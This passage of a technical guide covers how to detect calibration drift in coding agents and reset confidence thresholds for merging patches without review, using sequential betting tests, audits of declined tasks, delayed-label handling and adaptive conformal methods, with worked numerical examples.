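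Both errors persisted when the audit retrained the predictor, leaving out a different second model each time. These repetitions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the predictors all scored the same runs and any two shared seven of their eight training models. Both errors also appeared in each half of the tasks, which is more convincing. For most pairs of models, however, the predictor's errors were similar. The median difference after correction was about 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure, so the audit didn't support a general claim that calibration fails to transfer.

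Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, were largely inconclusive. The predictor never predicted success for GPT-5 mini. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted 45 failures with a gap of 6 points, but the interval, from −11 to 26, included zero.

The audit compared different models, not one agent before and after an update, and the confidence estimates came from an external predictor. Its results are most relevant to an engineer replacing the model in an agent. Good average calibration on other agents doesn't justify reusing a threshold without testing it on the new agent.

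### A different standard, or a different way of asking

Observed success can also fall because the engineer's tests have become stricter. After a patch corrupts the invoices dated 29 February, she might add tests for unusual dates. Some patches that would have passed in January now fail, although neither the agent nor its confidence has changed. Unless she reruns the new tests on the old patches, she'll wrongly conclude that the agent has got worse.

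In public projects too, the standard for merging has shifted over time and differs by type of work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests without a review fell steadily. Among projects that merged work without review, the unreviewed share was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes.

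Changing how an agent is asked for its confidence can change its estimate of success without changing how often it succeeds. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding prompt, for example, lowered the average estimate for the same patches. An engineer who adopted that prompt but kept a calibration correction fitted to estimates from the ordinary review prompt would reject some patches only because the prompt had changed.

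Storage faults can do more damage than a changed prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions an annotation tool that assigned a confidence of 1.0 to every entry it imported from older files. Those scores were for labels people had given to events in a run, but the same fault could affect an agent's estimates. Suppose a gate accepts 20% of patches, of which 5% fail, and the agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks overall. If a random tenth of the runs lose their confidence scores and the software fills in 1.0, the gate accepts all of those too. Selective risk rises from 5% to 17.5%, while mean confidence rises only from 0.60 to 0.64.

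### Reviewers and releases in one firm's agent

Most firms can't easily tell a change in their agent from a change in their reviewers. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, separated the two for Zara, an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a checklist of nine areas such as delays, interruptions and audio quality. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index, measured in standard deviations (SD). The reviewers also flagged critical failures, mostly audio and video that were badly out of sync.

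The raw index was almost flat, rising by 0.002 SD a month. But a second regular reviewer, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 SD lower than the first. With the difference between reviewers removed, the index rose by 0.53 SD over the period. A single adjustment for strictness would not have been enough, because the new reviewer was much harsher about delays, agreed with the first about frozen video, and flagged fewer critical failures.

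Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after each release with the two before:

| Release | Change in index | Change in critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | +0.20 SD | +4.7 points |
| 16 July | 0.00 SD | −0.8 points |
| 29 July | +0.12 SD | −0.7 points |

The April release coincided with a better index and more critical failures, so a firm watching only the index would have missed the rise in failures. With four batches per comparison, these figures are rough estimates and don't prove that the releases caused the changes. The largest jump, 0.34 SD, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release. Possible causes include an unrecorded change of settings, an update by the model's supplier, and a different mix of candidates. For example, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

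To estimate how long an evaluation stays useful, they modelled the agent's quality as a quantity that moves at random each week. If *P* is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation and *q* is the variance added each week, the standard deviation after *s* weeks is √(*P* + *qs*). Leaving out the movement across releases, the weekly movement had a standard deviation of 0.086, so *q* is 0.086². Their forecasts imply that *P* is about 0.003. The uncertainty matches the largest release effect, 0.20 SD, when

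*s* = (0.20² − 0.003)/0.086² ≈ 5 weeks.

The five-week estimate has a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. It depends heavily on the late-May jump, and without that jump the estimated weekly movement is zero. The estimate therefore reflects the risk of missing another sudden change more than any steady decline.

Zara doesn't write code, and the study measured changes in quality, not calibration, because it did not record confidence. Of its findings, the one about reviewers probably applies best to coding, because maintainers also disagree about patches. The five-week figure should not be applied to coding agents. Zhang and Esposito expect less unexplained change in an agent whose settings are all under version control and whose supplier serves a fixed, dated model, and more in one whose model can change under the same name. Claude Code went through three harmful changes in about six weeks in spring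 2026, so five weeks without an evaluation could be far too long for a similar product.

### Dated records of coding agents

Merge records provide the longest public series. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues examined 9,227 pull requests from five agents in 309 Python projects and divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. After adjusting for differences between agents and projects, they estimated merge rates of 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7% for the four parts. The differences between these rates were not statistically significant. Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the last part, while Claude, Copilot and Devin had higher rates in the last part than in the first.

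Better models may have offset harder tasks or more careful review, leaving the merge rate flat. The four parts also cover different dates in different projects, so a supplier's update can fall in a different part from one project to the next.

Records of what happens after merging are harder to use. *Who Finishes the Job?* summarises work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but that their changes to agents' code were more often corrections. The study compares agents with people and doesn't track agents over time, so it can't show whether an agent has become less reliable.

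Repeated benchmark runs keep the tasks and the standard more stable. Marginlab's tracker runs Claude Code on 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate is statistically significant only if it reaches about 13.8% in one day's results, 4.8% over 350 tasks, or 2.3% over 1,400. A 3% drop like the one Anthropic found would therefore take several weeks to confirm, but the instruction responsible was in use for only four days. The benchmark's faulty tests matter less for detecting drift than for measuring calibration, because they affect the results before and after a change in much the same way. But the tracker can't detect drift caused by users handing over harder work.

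No public dataset appears to track both the stated confidence and the success of one deployed coding agent over time. The closest is Koohestani and colleagues' six months of data on Mellum, which covers short code suggestions rather than agent runs. Princeton University's tracker measures both for agents, but it uses benchmarks and mostly compares different models. Public evidence shows that the quality of deployed coding agents changes, sometimes within days, but how much their calibration changes at the same time is unknown.

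## Monitoring calibration and resetting the threshold

Drift can begin at any time, so the engineer has to keep comparing confidence with results for as long as she merges patches unread. She needs a record of every task and a steady supply of labels, including some for tasks that would not normally be labeled.

### What to log

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.93 | Refitting the correction |
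| Corrected confidence | 0.80 | Comparing expected with observed success |
| Threshold and decision | 0.75, accepted | Calculating coverage and selective risk |
| Versions of the model, the agent's software and the confidence prompt | Dated identifiers | Linking a change in results to an update |
| Task type | Change to a report's layout | Finding errors that cancel in the average |
| Probability of a random audit | 10% | Weighting the audited runs |
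| Success label | 0 | Every comparison below |
| Source and date of the label | Reverted 19 days after merging | Handling late labels and changed tests |

When she makes the decision, she should store everything except the label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* ties each verdict to the version of the patch, the version of the program that checked it and the environment in which the check ran. If she later tightens her tests, she should add a second label and keep the first, so that she doesn't mistake the effect of stricter tests for a decline in the agent's performance.

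### Expected and observed successes

For a set of tasks with corrected confidences *pᵢ*, the expected number of successes is Σ *pᵢ*. The basic check is

*z* = (observed successes − expected successes) / √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of successes if the confidences are right and the tasks are independent. Suppose the engineer accepted 200 patches for her reporting tool, each with a confidence of 0.80. She expects 160 to work, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.16), or 5.7. If only 146 work, *z* is −14/5.7, or about −2.5. If the confidences were right, a shortfall this large would happen only about 1% of the time.

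A working patch gains her one hour and a broken one loses her three, so she needs 75% to work to break even. Only 73% worked, so the 200 patches lost her 16 hours instead of gaining the 40 she had expected.

The total can also look right while the confidences are badly wrong. Suppose 100 of the patches change the layout of reports and 94 of them work, while the other 100 change database queries and 66 work. The total is the expected 160, so *z* is zero. Within each group the standard deviation is 4, so *z* is +3.5 for layouts and −3.5 for queries. She still gains the 40 hours she expected, but she would have gained 76 by accepting only the layout changes. She should choose the groups in advance and keep them few, because every extra group adds a chance of a false alarm.

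### Why repeating the test causes false alarms

An engineer who raises an alarm when *z* is outside ±1.96 has a 5% chance of a false alarm if she checks once. If she checks every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about one in three when each check covers all her results so far, and to 93% when each covers only that week's patches. The first figure is lower because successive checks share most of their data.

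*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) applied a standard 10% test to simulated data whose true mean never changed. The test kept to its 10% false-alarm rate when applied once, but soon exceeded it when reapplied as data came in. Dividing the allowed error among the checks restores the guarantee but makes each check much less sensitive. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the twentieth check of a 5% test has an allowance of about 0.000005%, so only extremely strong evidence will trigger it.

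They also argue that an alarm should respond only to harmful changes. Their test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current failure rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance the user sets, such as five percentage points. A shift towards easier tasks therefore raises no alarm. The user can also replace the original rate with a fixed limit, which suits the engineer because her losses already determine the failure rate she can accept.

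### A test that allows repeated looks

The engineer can instead keep a running score that starts at 1. After each labelled patch with confidence *p* and success label *y*, she multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*p* − *y*),

where *λ* is a number she fixes before seeing the label, small enough that the score can't become negative. If the confidences are right, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/*δ* to at most *δ*. If she raises the alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often she looks.

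*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma et al., 2025) describes such a score as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the system is failing. Each outcome multiplies the wealth by 1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*), where *z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and *ε* is the target, the highest acceptable failure rate. This score tests selective risk against the target instead of testing the confidences, but the two scores are identical when every patch has a confidence of 0.80 and the target is 20%.

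With *λ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.80, each success multiplies the score by 0.9 and each failure by 1.4. After 146 successes and 54 failures the score is about 16, just short of an alarm, although the ordinary test gave a *z* of −2.5. The score requires stronger evidence because it has to remain valid when checked every day. If 27% of patches keep failing, the alarm takes about 215 patches on average, compared with about 42 at a failure rate of 40%.

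This score can also miss errors in opposite directions. For the layout and query changes together, it falls to 0.03. The engineer can keep a separate score for each group and raise the alarm when the average of the scores reaches 20. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) explains that averages of such scores keep the guarantee. The query score would be about 89 and the layout score nearly zero, so their average of 44 would raise the alarm.

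After a long period with few failures, the test takes longer to detect a rise in the failure rate. If only 10% of the first 100 patches fail, the score drops to 0.002, and a later failure rate of 40% then takes about 128 patches to detect instead of 42. Timans and colleagues shorten the delay by using only the most recent observations, which also makes false alarms more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and raising the alarm when any of them crosses its limit. This guarantees an average of at least 1/*δ* observations before a false alarm. With the limit at 1,000, she would get at most about one false alarm per 1,000 patches, and a failure rate of 40% would take about 97 patches to detect, whenever it began.

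In tests on images, Timans and colleagues found that monitoring only the average failure rate caused too many false alarms, while the betting scores stayed within their false-alarm limit but reacted later. The average can also hide a recent rise in failures. If 20% of 1,000 patches fail and then 40% of the next 200, the average over all 1,200 is only 23%.

The multiplication assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction. Suppose ten patches, each with a confidence of 0.80, all depend on the same new library, and nobody learns whether it works until after the merge. There is a 20% chance that all ten fail. Those failures would multiply the score by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, and set off a false alarm. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) addresses the same problem in economic forecasts and finds that one of the repairs greatly weakens the test.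 If all of a week's labels arrive before the next week's patches, the engineer can avoid the problem by averaging *p* − *y* over the week and multiplying once.

### Labels for the tasks nobody checks

The acceptance rule affects which labels she gets. She reads the declined patches for the invoicing software and learns whether they work, but she merges the accepted ones unread. For the reporting tool, a colleague fixes the declined bugs himself, so nobody learns what the agent would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never exist. A stored declined patch has a hidden label, which she can uncover by testing the patch. If the agent never attempted the bug, there is no label.

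De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve this. These corrections typically give more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but if the gate declines everything below 0.75, there are no labelled cases below 0.75 to reweight.

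To estimate how many handovers were needless, the engineer can run the agent on a random sample of the declined tasks, using a copy of the software without access to live data, and label the results without merging anything. If the gate hands over 400 tasks in a quarter and the agent succeeds on 12 of 40 sampled tasks, the 30% success rate suggests that about 120 of the 400 handovers were needless. The 95% interval runs from 17% to 47%, or from about 66 to 186 tasks.

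Accepting all 400 tasks would not have been better, since about 280 of the patches would have been broken. She can recover the other 120 only if confidence separates them from the broken ones, so she learns more by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 100 of the 400 tasks had a confidence between 0.50 and 0.75 and the other 300 had less. She samples 20 from each group and finds nine successes in the first and three in the second. Each success represents five tasks in the first group and 15 in the second, so she estimates 45 + 45 = 90 needless handovers. The success rate in the first sample is 45%, far below the 75% she needs, so she has no reason to lower the threshold.

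Accepted patches need random checks as well. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build such checks into the threshold itself. An expert reviews every decision with a confidence below the threshold, and each decision above it with a small probability *γ*. When the review finds an error, the threshold moves by

*η*(1 − *π* − *α*)/*π*,

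where *η* is a step size, *π* is the probability that this decision would be reviewed, and *α* is the share of errors allowed to escape review. With *η* = 0.01 and both *γ* and *α* at 0.1, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.08, because it stands for about ten errors that nobody saw. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

This rule limits the share of the agent's errors that escape review, which differs from selective risk. If an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, the gate accepts 40, and 10% of the errors escape, then six of the 40 accepted patches are broken, a selective risk of 15%. The guarantee needs no assumptions about drift or the quality of the confidences, but it is useful only after many errors. The escaped share is within (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*n* of the target, where *n* is the expected number of errors. With the values above, this margin is 110/*n*,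 so there is no guarantee at 100 errors, and the margin is still ten percentage points at 1,100.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on screening harmful requests, annotating text and labelling images. The escaped share mostly stayed close to the target, though two of the three versions slightly exceeded it on one safety benchmark. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right. This is optimistic for code, given how often the maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that their own projects had accepted.

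Spot checks detect drift slowly. If the engineer reads one accepted patch in ten, about 420 patches must be merged before she has the 42 labels she needs to detect a 40% failure rate. People will notice some of the bugs sooner.

### Labels that arrive after merging

A patch that nobody has reverted yet may still be broken. Suppose the engineer merged 200 patches 30 days ago, and developers have reverted 20 of them. Counting the rest as successes gives a success rate of 90%. In her older records, only 40% of the eventual reverts came within 30 days, so she should expect 20/0.4 = 50 reverts in all, a success rate of 75%. Even if the 40% is exact, the interval around that 75% runs from about 65% to 86%. The estimate also depends on people noticing bugs as quickly as before, and it leaves out the bugs they never notice.

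A simpler rule is to label every patch at the same age, say 60 days, and leave younger patches out of the comparison. This avoids counting a patch as good only because its faults haven't had time to appear, but the comparison is always two months out of date. She can use the 60-day labels to check the long-run failure rate and rely on random reviews for early warning.

Delayed labels also impair methods that adjust a threshold automatically. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows labels to arrive up to *D* rounds late and discards later ones, and terms in its error bounds grow by a factor of *D*. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies which unlabelled cases to track, and for how long, when there is capacity for only some of them.

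### What proxy signals can reveal

Before the labels arrive, the engineer can watch the mix of task types, the length of runs, the size of patches, the number of failed tool calls and the distribution of confidence. A sudden change in any of them shows that the agent or its work has changed, but not whether more patches are failing.

One common measure of change is the population stability index, Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share), summed over categories. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that financial firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, a rule of thumb without known error rates. When text corrections rise from half of the agent's tasks to three-quarters, as in the earlier example, the index is 0.27, which would trigger an alarm even though the agent's confidences are still exactly right.

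The opposite error, missing a real drop in success, is more dangerous. Suppose the firm moves its reports to a new version of its database. The bug reports look the same and the agent writes the same queries with the same confidence, so every signal computed from the tasks and the agent's behaviour stays the same, but more of the queries now fail. Solozobov tested this with about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and withholding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The combined proxies detected every case in which the transactions themselves changed, but none in which only the relation between transactions and fraud changed.

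Confidence alone also can't reveal a fall in the success rate. If 200 patches are each rated 0.80, their mean confidence is 0.80 whether 160 of them work or 100. Some monitoring tools estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence, but Solozobov points out that this method depends on calibration, which drift destroys. An engineer can use proxies to decide when to collect more labels, but not as a substitute for labels.

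### Thresholds that adjust themselves

If drift is gradual, the engineer can give recent runs more weight when she refits the correction and the threshold. The price is a smaller *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that would carry the same information:

*n*_eff = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*²,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of run *i*. If each run counts 1% less than the one after it, *n*_eff never exceeds 199, however many runs she has collected. If the gate accepts a fifth of them, that is about 40 accepted runs, too few to show a selective risk below 5% even without a single failure. After a sudden change, it also takes 69 new runs before they outweigh the old ones.

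*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts a cut-off after every result and doesn't need a model of the drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for models that return a set of possible answers, widening the sets after misses and narrowing them after hits. Applied to the engineer's gate, the rule is to change the threshold after each accepted patch by

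*γ*(*f* − *a*),

where *f* is 1 if the patch failed and 0 if it worked, *a* is the target risk and *γ* is now the step size. With a target of 20% and a step of 0.01, a failure raises the threshold by 0.008 and a success lowers it by 0.002, so the two balance when 20% of accepted patches fail.

Adding up the changes to the threshold gives a limit on the failure rate. Over *T* accepted patches, the average failure rate exceeds the target by (final threshold − initial threshold)/(*γT*), and the final threshold can't be much above 1, because the gate accepts nothing once the threshold passes 1. With an initial threshold of 0.75, the failure rate could be as high as 33% over the first 200 accepted patches and about 23% over the first 1,000. This limit holds for any kind of drift, even if the confidences become useless, because the threshold would then rise until the gate accepted nothing.

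If the threshold rises so high that no patches are accepted, there are no accepted patches to label, and the threshold would never come down again without random audits of declined tasks. The step size is also hard to choose. A small step adapts slowly, as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out, but with a large step, a few chance failures can raise the threshold enough to stop all acceptances.

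A long-run average also allows a bad month if good months offset it. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital whose contract caps the failure rate of a model's released answers at every moment. They treat every threshold as unsafe until a betting score shows that its selective risk is below the target, then use the most permissive threshold that has passed. They report that theirs was the only one of ten methods that stayed within its risk limit and still acted in every setting they tried.

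The certificate can take a long time to obtain. With 15 candidate thresholds, 95% confidence and a target of 5%, the method's formula for bet size would require about 2,200 released answers in a row without a failure. The method also requires an automatic checker that labels every answer immediately. A coding agent's tests could serve as the checker, but the certificate would then cover only the failures those tests detect.

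### ToolChain-CRC

In June 2026, Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, proposed a method specifically for agents that search for information and use tools. It works in five steps:

1. Give each step of a run a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, for example from a check on whether a retrieved document supports the answer.
2. Combine the scores into one for the whole run, 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, which is high if any step looks risky.
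3. Use conformal risk control on labelled runs to find the loosest limit on this score that meets the target.
4. As tasks change, give more weight to labelled runs that resemble the current ones, and lower the permitted risk by √(ln(*m*/*δ*)/(2*n*_eff)), where *m* is the number of candidate limits and *δ* the allowed probability of error.
5. Keep a betting score during use, and stop the agent or call a person if it reaches its limit.

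Without drift, the guarantee requires only that old and new runs are exchangeable. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. With drift, Opoku and Banahene must also assume that runs with similar features have similar risk. This assumption does not hold in the database example, where runs that look the same start to fail more often.

The most realistic test of ToolChain-CRC used an agent that retrieved passages from SQuAD, a public set of reading questions, and sometimes called a counting tool. Halfway through, the researchers made retrieval harder and increased the number of tool tasks. The target risk was 8%. After the change, the measured risk was 35.5% for a threshold based only on the final answer, 22.9% for one based on the whole run without adjustment for drift, and 5.5% for ToolChain-CRC.

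The 5.5% is the share of *all* tasks that the system both accepted and failed. ToolChain-CRC declined 86.4% of tasks, so about 0.055/0.136, or 40%, of the tasks it accepted failed. The other published figures support this reading. Retrieval failed on 91.4% of tasks, and the method counts a run as failed if any step failed, so at most 8.6% of tasks could have succeeded, yet the system accepted 13.6%. An engineer who took "accepted-trajectory risk" to mean selective risk would expect about one in 18 accepted patches to be broken, when the actual rate would be about two in five. The method still improved on the threshold based on the final answer, which had a selective risk of 81% by the same calculation.

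Adjusting for drift also requires a large sample. The average effective sample size in this test was about 321. At 95% confidence, the reduction in step 4 exceeds the whole 8% target with four or more candidate limits, so the system could not have accepted anything under the drift guarantee. With 20 candidates, keeping the reduction to four points would require an effective sample of about 1,900. In a separate check on simulated tasks, the estimated margin for drift was 67.5 points. Opoku and Banahene present this margin as a warning signal, not a certificate, which seems right.

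In most of the other experiments, scoring the whole run was enough to meet the target, and the adjustment for drift added only a little caution. None of the tests involved a language model or code. Step 2 would also suit a coding agent poorly because, like multiplying step confidences, it doesn't account for mistakes the agent later fixes. The engineer could use the weighting and the effective sample size as diagnostics, but she should keep the whole run's outcome as her label and measure selective risk directly.

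### Responding to an alarm

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Accepted patches fail too often, but confidence still ranks them well | Raise the threshold at once, then refit the correction |
| One type of task fails too often | Stop accepting that type and leave the others alone |
| High-confidence patches fail about as often as the rest | Suspend automatic acceptance, since a higher threshold won't help |
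| Proxies have moved, but there are few new labels | Audit more patches before changing anything permanently |
| Audits find many successes just below the threshold | Collect more labels there before lowering it |
| The model, its software or the confidence prompt has changed | Suspend automatic acceptance until the new version passes a test |

The engineer can set a temporary threshold for the 200 reporting patches by adjusting for the fall in the odds of success. At a stated confidence of 0.80, the odds have fallen from 4 to 2.7 (0.73/0.27), a factor of 0.68. If the same factor applies at other confidences, a patch needs a stated confidence of about 0.82 to have a 75% chance of working. The 73% success rate is uncertain, and using the bottom of its 95% interval, 67%, gives a safer threshold of about 0.86. She can apply this threshold the same day, because if it is too strict for a few weeks,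 her colleague will only have more work to do.

Refitting the correction takes longer, since Platt scaling needs 100 to 200 labelled runs. She should include runs from after the alarm. An alarm is more likely after a stretch of bad luck, so a correction fitted only to the runs that triggered it will tend to be too pessimistic. Lowering the threshold should take more evidence than raising it, because a threshold that is too low lets broken patches be merged. If she has suspended automatic acceptance, she can restore it one type of task at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority this way, without treating success in one class of action as evidence for another.

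Teams should recheck the threshold whenever they make a planned model update, rather than wait for an alarm. If a new model raised the failure rate among accepted patches from 20% to 40%, the betting score would need about 42 labelled patches to detect the change, and 17 broken patches would already be in the program. If the rate rose only to 27%, about 58 broken patches would get in before the alarm.

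She can learn the same thing without the damage by running the new version on past bugs, or alongside the old one on current bugs without merging its patches. She then refits the correction on one set of tasks and tests the threshold on another. The test again needs at least 11 accepted patches without a failure for the reporting tool and 29 for the invoicing software. If her supplier can change the model without notice, she should ask for a fixed, dated version, or regularly rerun a small set of past bugs to catch large changes.
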